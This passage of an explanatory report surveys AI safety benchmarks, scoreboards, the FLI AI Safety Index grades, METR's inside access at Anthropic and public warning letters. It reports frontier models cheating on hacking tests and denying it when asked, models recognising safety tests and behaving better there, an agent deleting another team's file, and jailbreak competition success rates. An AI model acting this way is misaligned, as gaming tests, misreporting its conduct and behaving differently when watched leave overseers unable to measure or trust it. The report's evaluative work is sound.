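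CAIS publishes a single average score, which is convenient for journalists and busy officials, along with the components. Anyone making a decision should start with the components and set a limit for each danger that matters to them before looking at the average.

### Safetywashing

Gemini 3 Pro's ninth place is a good sign in one respect, because it suggests that the Risk Index is more than a measure of ability. CAIS researchers showed in a 2024 paper that many older safety benchmarks were just measures of ability. They used the word "safetywashing" for presenting ordinary progress in AI as progress on safety.

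They collected dozens of models' scores on standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. They combined these into one capability score per model using principal component analysis, a statistical method for summarising many related measurements. That score accounted for about three-quarters of the variation in the models' test results. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely each safety ranking matched the capability ranking.

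On several popular benchmarks, models' safety rankings closely matched their capability rankings. For TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, the correlation was about 0.8, so capability could account for nearly two-thirds of the variation in the safety ranking (0.8² = 0.64). A company that made its model larger and changed nothing else could expect a better "truthfulness" score. Scores on tests of bias and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) did not improve with capability in this way.

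Results also depend on the scoring method. The Brier score, the measure of forecasting accuracy that Narayanan and Kapoor examined, improves (falls) when a model gets more answers right, so it improved with capability. Calibration error hardly improved with capability, which may be why the Risk Index uses it for Humanity's Last Exam.

For WMDP, the correlation between capability and safety was strongly negative, because a model that knows more biology also knows more dangerous biology. So WMDP doesn't measure something separate from capability either. CAIS defends the benchmark by arguing that developers can deliberately lower a model's score for dangerous knowledge, through unlearning or other safeguards, without making the model worse at everything else.

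When scores on a safety benchmark correlate strongly with general ability, the benchmark adds little to what people already know from ability tests, and a better score isn't evidence that the developer made a special effort on safety. The property it measures can still be important, just as experienced drivers are safer because they crash less. The finding is also specific to the models available in 2024, so an assessor should recalculate the correlation with current models before citing any safety benchmark. This takes an afternoon if the scores are public.

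### What the 2026 reviews found

Two reviews surveyed the field of AI safety benchmarks. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann et al., 2026) examined 210 benchmarks and compared their methods with those of safety engineering. *AISafetyBenchExplorer* (Solanke, 2026) catalogued 195 and recorded exactly how each one calculates its scores.

Yu and colleagues found that 170 of the benchmarks they reviewed, or 81%, test only for known failures, using prompts written in advance. Another 33 test for new versions of a known problem, and two test for behaviour nobody had anticipated. Only about a third list the risks they leave out. Tests for known dangers are easier to write, so the imbalance is understandable, but it leaves developers free to fix only what the tests cover.

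Severity gets even less attention. In 79% of the benchmarks, the main or only result is a pass or fail rate, which may count a rude joke and instructions for a weapon as one failure each. Only 36 of the 210 distinguish levels of severity, and 14 of those give a principled reason for where the levels fall.

Yu and colleagues propose multiplying a model's failure rate by how often people make that kind of request in real life:

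calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × real-world prevalence

They illustrate this with refusal rates for Claude 3 Haiku, an older model, and the share of each kind of request in a large collection of real conversations. The last column below shows the results of their formula for these inputs.

| Type of request | Refusal rate | Share of real requests | Harmful answers per million requests |
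|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 11 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 69 |
| Violence and extremism | 80.6% | 0.79% | about 1,500 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 5.93% | about 9,000 |

(The paper's own table gives 11,500 for violence and 1,200 for sexual content, which do not follow from its inputs.)

The refusal rates all look respectable, but the expected number of harmful answers varies by a factor of about 800. The method works well for everyday harms but is much less suitable for catastrophic ones. Catastrophic requests are so rare that the expected number will always be close to zero, and a single success could matter more than 10,000 failures combined. The method therefore has to be followed by an estimate of severity.

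Solanke found that benchmarks often use the same name for different measurements. A "safety score" may mean that a model leaked no forbidden information, that it adapted its advice to a vulnerable user, or that it followed medical ethics. A low MASK result is good in the Risk Index but bad in Concordia AI's reports, so anyone copying figures into a comparison needs to check for every row whether higher or lower is better.

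Separate scores for safety and helpfulness can also mislead. A model that withholds forbidden information in 80% of cases and provides permitted information in 80% may do both correctly in 60% to 80% of cases, depending on how often the two kinds of mistake occur in the same case. Solanke praises NESSiE, a benchmark that counts a case as a success only if the model does both, because a model can't pass by refusing everything or answering everything.

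Solanke classed the software of 137 of the 195 benchmarks as stale, and 165 test only in English. A model may have weaker safeguards in languages that nobody tested, and people who want to misuse it can use those languages.

### Cheating and recognising tests

Benchmarks rest on the assumption that models do the task as set. In July 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute reported that all five frontier models it had checked for cheating on hacking tasks had cheated, and that most did not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). Cheating meant going outside the task or breaking its rules, for example by looking up a published answer. The rates ran from 7.8% of attempts for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, according to a Chinese news report on the same tests (茄子, 2026, *最新安全评估报告*). The institute's staff read the runs by hand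 before publishing ability scores, so cheating should not have inflated the scores. They cautioned that cheating need not involve anything like a human intention to deceive.

Cheating can greatly inflate models' test scores when nobody checks for it carefully. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) examined 1,518 runs by 22 models on hacking tasks from Cybench. The models passed 41.5% of the time on average, but only 26.1% of the time without cheating. Telling them not to cheat, with a list of forbidden behaviour and a warning of automatic failure, reduced cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, although four models cheated more. Earlier audits found cheating in at most a few per cent of Cybench runs, which suggests that the auditors missed many cases or that newer models cheat more.

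The ranking of models by how often they cheat can change from one test to another. The Center for AI Safety reported that METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating on software tasks more often than any other public model it had tested under the same conditions. In the British tests, GPT-5.4 cheated slightly more often, in 67 of 475 attempts compared with 60 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

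Models may also recognise that they are being evaluated. Constantin (2026) reported in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* that Neo Research found this in two Chinese models, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. OpenAI has said that its newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers, according to a headline on AIAIAI.FYI's *AI safety* page. Recognition distorts test results only if it changes how the model behaves. For example, if a model recognises 60% of tests and always behaves well in those, but misbehaves 10% of the time when it suspects nothing, evaluators will measure a misbehaviour rate of 4%. Users whom the model never mistakes for evaluators will experience a rate of 10%.

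Cheating makes a model look more capable than it is, and recognising a test can make it look better behaved. The first error affects capability scores and the second affects propensity scores, which measure how a model tends to behave, so an assessor can't assume that they cancel out. Assessors can guard against both by reading a sample of full runs as well as the scores, comparing test behaviour with records of real use, and asking the evaluator how often models appeared to notice the test. A propensity score published without that information deserves less weight than a capability score from the same evaluator.

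### Newer scoreboards

CAIS's Dashboard now has competitors. Two of them appeared on 1 December 2026.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers 17 benchmarks and has reports on 78 models. Hendrycks helped to launch Gray Swan but gave up his shares. The company keeps the questions private and sorts the results into nine areas, four of which it calls catastrophic: chemical weapons, biological weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It publishes the results for each benchmark separately, so readers can see where a model is weak.

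| Model, November 2026 | Chemical safeguards broken | Biological safeguards broken | Cheating on ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% | 0.8% |
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% | 1.1% |
| Google Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% | 8.0% |

The safeguard columns give the chance that a single attempt succeeds, and the last column gives the share of runs in which an agent took a forbidden shortcut. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes an agent that had to free storage space and deleted a large file another team was still using. The seven models that cheated least all came from OpenAI and Anthropic. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8% of runs, nearly eight times the rate of Gemini 4 Neon, also from Google, so the developer's name is a poor guide to how a particular model will behave.

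The narrower Artificial Analysis Safety Index combines five evaluations of whether models refuse harmful requests and still answer similar harmless ones, according to Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026). Without the harmless requests, a model that refused everything would rank first. The index gives more weight to refusing harmful requests than to answering harmless ones. With hypothetical weights of two to one, a model that refused everything would score 67 out of 100, and one that refused 90% of harmful requests and answered 95% of harmless ones would score 92.

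The index covers only requests that almost everyone condemns, such as help with chemical weapons or abusing children. It leaves out bias, manipulation and privacy, where the right answer often depends on judgement or context. That makes the score easier to defend, but a model could score very well and still lie to its users or cheat when acting as an agent. Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' own services. It runs open models (those that anyone can download) without added safety filters, because someone misusing one could leave the filters out. This approach is realistic, but it means that a closed model's result partly reflects the company's filters.

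The research organisation FAR.AI took another approach in July 2026. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates what it would cost an attacker to get reliable help from each of four leading models with a chemical, biological or cyber attack, and reports the domain where each model is weakest. Cost is easy to use in a risk model because an assessor can compare it with what different kinds of attacker could afford. The approach also avoids the averaging problem that made Models A and B look equal.

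| Scoreboard | What it mainly measures | How it combines results | What a good score leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAIS Risk Index | Harmful tendencies, overconfidence and weak safeguards | Plain average of components | Whether one component is very bad |
| Frontier Hazard Tracker | Safeguards and the behaviour of agents | Separate results | How much each result matters |
| Artificial Analysis Safety Index | Refusing harmful requests while answering harmless ones | Average that favours refusals | Honesty, cheating and loss of control |
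| AI Security Leaderboard | The cost of defeating safeguards | Weakest domain | What the model does when nobody attacks it |

The AI Security Leaderboard and the Frontier Hazard Tracker are probably the most useful of these for assessing misuse. For loss of control, the Tracker's tests of agents resemble real work more closely than the text-based games in the Risk Index do.

The scoreboards are not fully independent. Gray Swan also led the development of the Agent Red Teaming benchmark in CAIS's Risk Index, and it supported the list of risks that Artificial Analysis launched alongside its own index. Nvidia and Microsoft, which both develop AI models, were the main partners in writing that list. Because of these links, the same company ranking first on every scoreboard would be weaker evidence than if the scoreboards were independent.

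### From a score to a risk estimate

SaferAI's estimates of misuse use three inputs, which are attempts, chance of success and harm. A benchmark score helps estimate only the chance of success, and only partly, so SaferAI also needs other sources.

CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* points out that a model may help to design an experiment without supplying the materials, or explain uranium enrichment without supplying centrifuges. The same model can therefore create very different risks depending on whether its user is a novice, a trained expert or a state weapons programme. An assessor should list the steps that each kind of user could not complete alone and mark those where the model would help.

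Uplift studies measure how much a model adds to what people could do without it. Researchers give some participants the model and others only ordinary resources such as the internet. If 5% of novices finish a laboratory task without the model and 8% finish with it (both figures invented), the model adds three percentage points. A model's score of 60% on a virology test doesn't measure this difference. Uplift studies are slow and expensive, and a better model may be available by the time one is finished.

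**How often they would try.** A rate per attempt can look reassuringly small. If attempts were independent, halving the chance of breaking a safeguard from 3% to 1.5% would lower an attacker's chance of at least one success in 200 attempts only from 99.8% to 95%:

1 − 0.97²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.998 and 1 − 0.985²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.951

Real attempts are not independent. In a public competition that Gray Swan ran in November 2026, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages, and 2.8% of the messages succeeded. That is over 1,200 messages per person, so with equal skill and effort practically everyone should have succeeded at least once. Only 1,179 people did, about a quarter. Some of the others probably gave up early, but skill must account for much of the difference. An average break rate is therefore too high for most people and too low for the skilled few, who are the ones an assessor should worry about.

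After the model answers, the developer may notice and close the account, a supplier may refuse an order, or the attacker may make a mistake. Each of these belongs in the pathway as a separate step.

Yu and colleagues found that hardly any benchmarks estimate how severe the results of an attack would be. That estimate has to come from specialists in public health, power grids or whatever else the attack would damage.

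If a model never fails in n independent runs of a test, the result rules out only failure rates above about 3/n, at the usual 95% confidence level. Gray Swan's cheating test has 25 scenarios, and the evaluators repeat each version five times, which makes at least 125 runs. A model that never cheated in 125 independent runs could still have a true cheating rate as high as 2.4%. To show that an agent causes a disaster less than once in a million tasks, the level at which the Bureau of Reclamation stops asking for safer dams, evaluators would need about three million runs without a disaster under realistic conditions. No existing benchmark has nearly that many runs, so for failures that rare an assessor has to rely on limits to what the agent can reach, such as keeping it away from the controls of a power grid.

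## Grading the companies that build AI

A safety benchmark measures how one version of a model behaves in one set of tests. To judge whether the developer is careful, an assessor also has to know who can stop a release, how well the company protects the model from theft, and whether staff start using it before anyone has tested it. In 2026, for example, a panel of experts found that Alibaba Cloud's models did better on safety benchmarks than expected. But the panel gave the company an F for risk assessment, and Alibaba had not published a safety framework, a policy on which dangers a company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Its next model could be much worse, and outsiders would have little reason to expect the company to notice in time.

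Several organisations grade companies as well as models. Most use public documents. METR has also worked inside Anthropic, where it saw far more but could not publish most of its best evidence.

### How the AI Safety Index works

The best-known report card is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute (FLI). FLI published the first edition in late 2024 and the fourth in July 2026. FLI wants to make safety practices easy to compare, and so create ["reputational pressure"](Future of Life Institute) on companies to improve.

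The Future of Life Institute (FLI) picked nine companies for its *AI Safety Index*, mainly from the top of Arena, a leaderboard that ranks chatbots by users' votes. It also wanted at least one company from each of North America, Europe and Asia. DeepSeek had no model in the top ten when FLI made its selection, but FLI kept it for one more edition. The Summer 2025 edition of the *AI Safety Index* (2025) left out Safe Superintelligence, a company that wants to build very advanced AI but had not released a frontier model. This is a significant gap, because a model can be dangerous before anyone sells it.

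**Indicators.** The 2026 edition has 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment (6), current harms (9), safety frameworks (4), existential safety (4), governance and accountability (4), and information sharing (10). One current harms indicator uses the CAIS benchmarks behind the Risk Index. All six domains count equally, so a governance indicator makes up 1/24 of the overall grade on average, and an information-sharing indicator 1/60.

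Two of the information-sharing indicators are whether the company answered FLI's survey and whether it endorsed FLI's 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence for now. With equal weights, they would make up only 1/30 of the overall grade, but FLI would look more impartial if it left out its own petition.

**Evidence.** FLI's staff collected public evidence up to 3 June 2026, including companies' technical documents, research papers, benchmark results and news reports. They also sent each company 35 questions on subjects that companies rarely discuss in public, such as whistleblowing and their own staff's use of new models. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and the Chinese company Z.ai replied. For the first time, xAI did not reply.

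Seven outside experts read the evidence and gave each company a letter from A+ to F in the domains they knew best. FLI told them to grade against absolute standards, not to rank the companies against one another, but let each expert decide how to weight the indicators. FLI converted the letters to numbers (4.0 for an A, 3.0 for a B and so on down to 0 for an F), averaged the experts' grades in each domain, and then averaged the six domain scores. Each company's overall grade is the highest letter whose threshold it reaches. Anthropic's 2.66 is a C+ because a B- starts at 2.7.

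With so few graders, one person can noticeably change a company's score. If one of four experts grading a domain lowers a company's grade from B to D, the company's score falls by 0.5 in that domain and by about 0.08 overall.

### The Summer 2026 grades

| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
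| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
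| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

Companies received their worst grades for existential safety, which covers their plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. One expert called Anthropic's plan "sensible but entirely inadequate". On risk assessment, the panel found that no company had run a human uplift trial on the model FLI examined, and that almost none had arranged a truly independent review of its safety tests.

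The panel also objected that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause development if their models approached danger thresholds. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) led with this retreat. Anthropic, for example, had replaced a promise to pause on its own with one to consider pausing, depending on what its competitors did. One expert thought this had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Yet Anthropic's grade for its framework rose from C+ to B- in the same edition, because the panel liked its detailed thresholds, its named responsible officer and its provision for outside review. A reviewer who cared most about whether a company would pause might reasonably have lowered the grade.

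### Changes since 2025

The table also gives the overall scores from the Summer 2025 and winter editions of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025).

| Company | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 (C+) | 2.67 (C+) | 2.66 (C+) |
| OpenAI | 2.10 (C) | 2.31 (C+) | 2.28 (C) |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 (C-) | 2.08 (C) | 2.01 (C) |
| Meta | 1.06 (D) | 1.10 (D) | 1.32 (D+) |
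| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | 0.62 (F) | 1.12 (D) | 0.88 (D-) |
| Alibaba Cloud | not graded | 0.98 (D-) | 0.87 (D-) |
| xAI | 1.23 (D) | 1.17 (D) | 0.65 (F) |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 (F) | 1.02 (D) | 0.47 (F) |
| Mistral | not graded | not graded | 0.33 (F) |

The average score of the seven companies graded in all three editions rose from 1.40 to 1.64 and then fell to 1.47. OpenAI lost its C+ because its score dropped by 0.03, which is too small a change to be meaningful. xAI's drop of 0.52 is more substantial. The panel cited reports that people had used xAI's Grok model to make sexual images of children, and found no evidence that the company had a meaningful safety team.

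Some of the changes in scores may come from the grading. FLI admitted in the Summer 2025 edition that its method was "rather Western-centric", because it rewarded voluntary policies and disclosure, which are less common in China. In the winter edition it gave the panel a summary of Chinese regulation, and the scores of Z.ai and DeepSeek rose by 0.50 and 0.65. The panel also grew from six people to eight, so it is unclear how much of the rise came from the companies' own efforts. FLI kept the summary in 2026, but both scores fell.

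The Index may have had some effect on the companies. In Summer 2025 FLI advised Anthropic to publish its whistleblowing policy, and Anthropic had done so by the 2026 edition. New laws and competition may also have contributed. But a company gives up little by publishing a policy, and in the same period the leading companies weakened their promises to pause, which could require major sacrifices.

### Changing the weights

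Someone who cares mainly about catastrophes might count only the domains of risk assessment, safety frameworks and existential safety. FLI published only letter grades for each domain in 2026, so the calculation below uses the lowest number for each grade. For example, Anthropic's new score is (2.3 + 2.7 + 1.3) / 3 = 2.10.

| Company | Published place | Score on three domains | New place |
|---|---|---|---|
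| Anthropic | 1 | 2.10 | 1 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 1.97 | 2 |
| Google DeepMind | 3 | 1.77 | 3 |
| Meta | 4 | 1.00 | 4 |
| Z.ai | 5 | 0.23 | joint 6 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 6 | 0.23 | joint 6 |
| xAI | 7 | 0.57 | 5 |
| DeepSeek | 8 | 0.00 | joint 8 |
| Mistral | 9 | 0.00 | joint 8 |

The order changes only in the lower half, where xAI moves from seventh to fifth. Anthropic's lead over OpenAI shrinks from 0.38 to 0.13, which is too small to rely on because a single letter grade can cover 0.4 points or more.

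The Summer 2025 edition gave exact scores for each domain, which avoids this problem. With the same three domains, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind again keep their places, and Meta (0.94) moves ahead of xAI (0.58). Readers can therefore be fairly confident about which three companies lead, but not about the order of the rest.

### Comparing safety frameworks

SaferAI, a French nonprofit, rates only how companies say they will manage risk, using four criteria. Risk identification measures how thoroughly a company looks for dangers. Risk analysis and evaluation covers whether it turns its limits into measurable thresholds. Risk treatment covers its safeguards, and risk governance covers who is responsible and who checks them.

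FLI uses SaferAI's criteria and evidence for its safety frameworks domain but leaves the scoring to its panel. The two organisations' results differed in 2025, and FLI attributed this to the panel's weights. One expert on the panel gave more weight to treatment and governance, because a good understanding of risk achieves little if nobody has the power to act on it. That reasoning seems right. Since both ratings start from the same evidence, agreement between them adds little support for either.

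METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) is closer to a checklist. It compares twelve companies' frameworks and records which of nine elements each contains. All twelve describe safeguards for released models and some form of accountability. Nine set capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which a model would need stronger protection. Eight give conditions for halting development. Only seven commit to trying hard to bring out a model's full abilities during tests, which matters because a poorly tested model can appear to be below a threshold it has already reached.

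The comparison also lists the dangers each framework covers. Most frameworks include biological weapons and cyberattacks, but only those of Google DeepMind, the Korean company Naver and xAI explicitly name misalignment or loss of control. Microsoft and the start-up Magic cover related dangers, such as a model that can copy itself to other computers.

A checklist is easy to verify, but it doesn't distinguish firm promises from vague ones. METR found all nine elements in the frameworks of six companies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and the Emirati company G42. A few months later, FLI's panel gave Anthropic's framework a B- and Meta's a C-, and criticised four of the six companies for weakening their promises to pause. Anyone using such a comparison should check which version of each framework it covers and read the exact wording of the conditions for stopping.

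### What METR saw inside Anthropic

Companies have given METR increasing access since 2025. Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts of its report for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). The companies could decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed but had no editorial control, according to backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*. METR also investigated how OpenAI's agents behaved in the Hugging Face break-in and published its findings in August 2026.

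METR has criticised companies that gave it access. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated AI research. Anthropic had surveyed its staff about how they used its models, and METR thought the answers were weak evidence because of the small sample and the wording of the questions.

METR's longest stay produced its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how much AI is speeding up the development of better AI. If the speedup is large, assessors and governments will have less time to respond to each new model.

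METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. As usual, METR accepted free use of the company's models but no payment.

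METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The main measurement was Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks. Scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

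METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. On the simplest reading, if Anthropic's pace doubled, it would have risen by about 20% without AI, and AI added the other 80 percentage points.

Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could disclose the redactions and whether its findings depended on the missing material. METR reported that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Anthropic said it aimed to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a good reason, since a guide to faster AI research would make the problem worse. But redaction also lets the company choose what the public sees, and much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations.

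Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. He adds that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems on their own, less than a year away. Readers who doubt this cannot check most of the evidence. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) opened with the main finding, that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, without limiting it to well-specified tasks.

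### Public evidence and inside access

The clearest benefit of access came from comparing the public and private versions of one report. In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version, where it put its central estimate just below two and said the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

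The public statement made a close judgement sound clear-cut, though it was not false. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in July was low, but also found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A panel like FLI's, which relies on public documents, would have seen only the more reassuring sentence.

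Inside access is too slow to replace public grading. METR's staff spent about 27 person-weeks on one question at one company, and at that rate the same question would take nearly five person-years for all nine companies in the Index. Companies must also agree to inside access, and the least careful are probably the least likely to agree. The best arrangement would use public grades to compare companies and inside access to check the most important claims. A government institute could then read the unredacted version and say whether the redactions were fair.

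### Objections to the grades

Critics can object that a report card based on public documents rewards disclosure more than safety. FLI accepts much of this. It says it often can't distinguish a company that does little from one that publishes little, has to assume official reports are truthful, and can't assess how well companies protect their models from theft. It tries to fill the gaps with its survey and chooses indicators that have enough evidence.

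Removing the information-sharing domain does not eliminate disclosure's effect on the grades, because disclosure affects the other five domains too. The companies' order stays the same, with Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud still too close to separate. Disclosure can also count against a company. OpenAI was the only one to reveal how its outside testing related to internal use, and the panel then criticised it because the testing had finished only after many staff were using the model.

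Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) grades companies only on transparency. Companies that let anyone download their models scored higher than those that did not. FLI's panel criticised Meta, Zhipu AI and DeepSeek in 2025 for releasing models in this way, because users can remove the safeguards. Letting anyone download a model can therefore make a company more transparent and the model easier to misuse.

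The panel members also come from a small professional network. David Krueger initiated CAIS's 2023 statement on extinction risk and has been affiliated with CSER and with a Berkeley centre directed by Stuart Russell, another panel member. Robert Trager works with GovAI, and Yi Zeng leads the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. In comments on the Future of Life Institute's website, Krueger called the companies' lack of progress towards credible safety plans "scandalous".

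FLI replies that it chose the experts for their knowledge and lack of conflicts of interest. It says they come from several countries and from both technical and policy backgrounds, but concedes that those backgrounds shape their judgements. The seven experts share a concern about extreme risks, so their grades are not independent evidence. FLI keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell whether a C reflects agreement or an average of As and Fs. It could publish the range of grades in each domain without naming anyone, and add an aviation or nuclear safety regulator to the panel.

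Finally, people may take first place as proof that a company is safe enough. FLI responds that its standards are absolute and that even the leader got only a C+. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) also points out that the scores do not certify how safely any model performs. But as with the Risk Index, an average can hide a weakness. Anthropic's B+ for information sharing partly offsets its D+ for existential safety. If each company's overall grade were its worst domain grade, Anthropic and OpenAI would get a D+, Google DeepMind a D and the other six an F. A regulator using the Index would first have to decide what a company must do to pass.

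## Warning the public through joint statements

To reach voters, existential risk organisations write a sentence or a short letter and ask well-known people to sign it. Few voters will ever read a report card with 37 indicators, although one is useful to a regulator. A joint statement shows who agrees with a claim, but it gives no method and usually no probability, so readers can check little except the names.

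Signatures are evidence of expert support, because experts seldom put their reputations behind something they consider nonsense. But they are weaker evidence than a survey, because the organisers of a statement rarely publish how many people they asked. AI Impacts, by contrast, reported that about 15% of the researchers it contacted took part in its survey. A list of 350 names could mean that 87.5% of the people asked agreed to sign, or 3.5%, depending on whether the organisers asked 400 people or 10,000.

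A signature is also very weak evidence of how likely the signatory thinks the danger is. The median superforecaster in the 2022 persuasion tournament put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%. With eight billion people alive, that is an expected loss of about 30 million lives, so a forecaster with that estimate could sincerely sign a call to make the risk a priority, as could someone whose estimate is 50%.

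### The extinction statement of May 2023

CAIS released the best-known statement, which is 22 words long, on 30 May 2023. Its signatories agreed that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war.

David Krueger, then at Cambridge, had suggested a single-sentence statement, and the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) wrote it and deliberately kept it short. Hendrycks told the *New York Times* that a long menu of proposals would have diluted the message. The short text also allowed people who disagreed about remedies to sign. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* pointed out that the preamble, where CAIS gave its reasons, was more than twice as long as the statement. CAIS explained that experts found it hard to voice their worst fears, and that it wanted to create "common knowledge" of how many shared them.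 A belief is common knowledge when people also know that others hold it. A professor who worries in private may keep quiet until she knows that her colleagues worry too and won't think her a crank for saying so. In *Statement on AI extinction signed by AGI labs top academics*, a post from the same day, CAIS hoped to bring the subject further into the "Overton window", the range of ideas that people can discuss without seeming extreme.

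More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) statement on extinction risk from AI, according to *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023). They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (CAIS, 2023) also lists professors from Chinese universities, specialists in pandemics and nuclear technology, and a former president of Estonia. CAIS confirmed each signature by email or personal contact, a sensible precaution because pranksters had added false names, including Xi Jinping's, to another AI letter two months earlier.

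Meta's leaders did not sign. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, had shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, but he argued that superhuman AI was nowhere near the top of the list of existential risks, largely because it did not exist yet.

Much of the press coverage focused on the executives who signed. IT Brew's *AI CEOs sign statement warning they're ushering in risk of extinction* (2023) remarked that the list was full of prominent people building the technology. Governments responded quickly. Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, said his government was looking at the risk very carefully, and a week later he announced the AI safety summit that Britain hosted in November. In September Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted the sentence in her annual address to the European Parliament.

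The statement was not the only cause of this. Sunak had met the heads of the same three AI companies on 24 May, six days before CAIS released it, and his government's account of the meeting already mentioned existential threats. The statement probably gave politicians something authoritative to quote on a subject they had begun to take seriously. Journalists still use it this way. ABC7 San Francisco's *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026), an Associated Press report, cites it shortly after stating that experts have reached no consensus on how likely a catastrophe is.

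### Other letters, from 2015 to 2026

The field's first large letter came out of the Puerto Rico conference that CSER helped to organise in January 2015. Thousands of researchers called for more work on making AI systems reliable and beneficial, and attached a list of suitable research topics. They asked for something most AI researchers would welcome, and did not mention extinction. Musk's $10 million for research grants followed within days.

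The Future of Life Institute (FLI) made a much harder request in March 2023, when it called on every AI laboratory to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Meyer (2023), in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers*, contrasted this demand with the brevity of the CAIS statement. More than 30,000 people eventually signed the FLI letter, but no leading developer paused. The signatories included Musk, who had registered his own AI company, xAI, about two weeks before the letter appeared.

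In October 2025 FLI called for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is strong public support for building it and broad scientific agreement that it can be safe. Hinton and Bengio signed again, as did people with opposing politics, such as Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser.

*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which calls for keeping humans in charge of AI, relies more on organisations than on famous scientists. More than forty organisations have endorsed it, including the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders and Progressive Democrats of America. Unlike a professor, a union can mobilise its members. But its endorsement shows only what its leaders decided, and many members may never have heard of the declaration.

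| Statement | Organiser | What signatories wanted | Signatories | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puerto Rico letter, January 2015 | FLI, with help from CSER | Research on reliable and beneficial AI | Thousands of researchers | Musk funded research grants |
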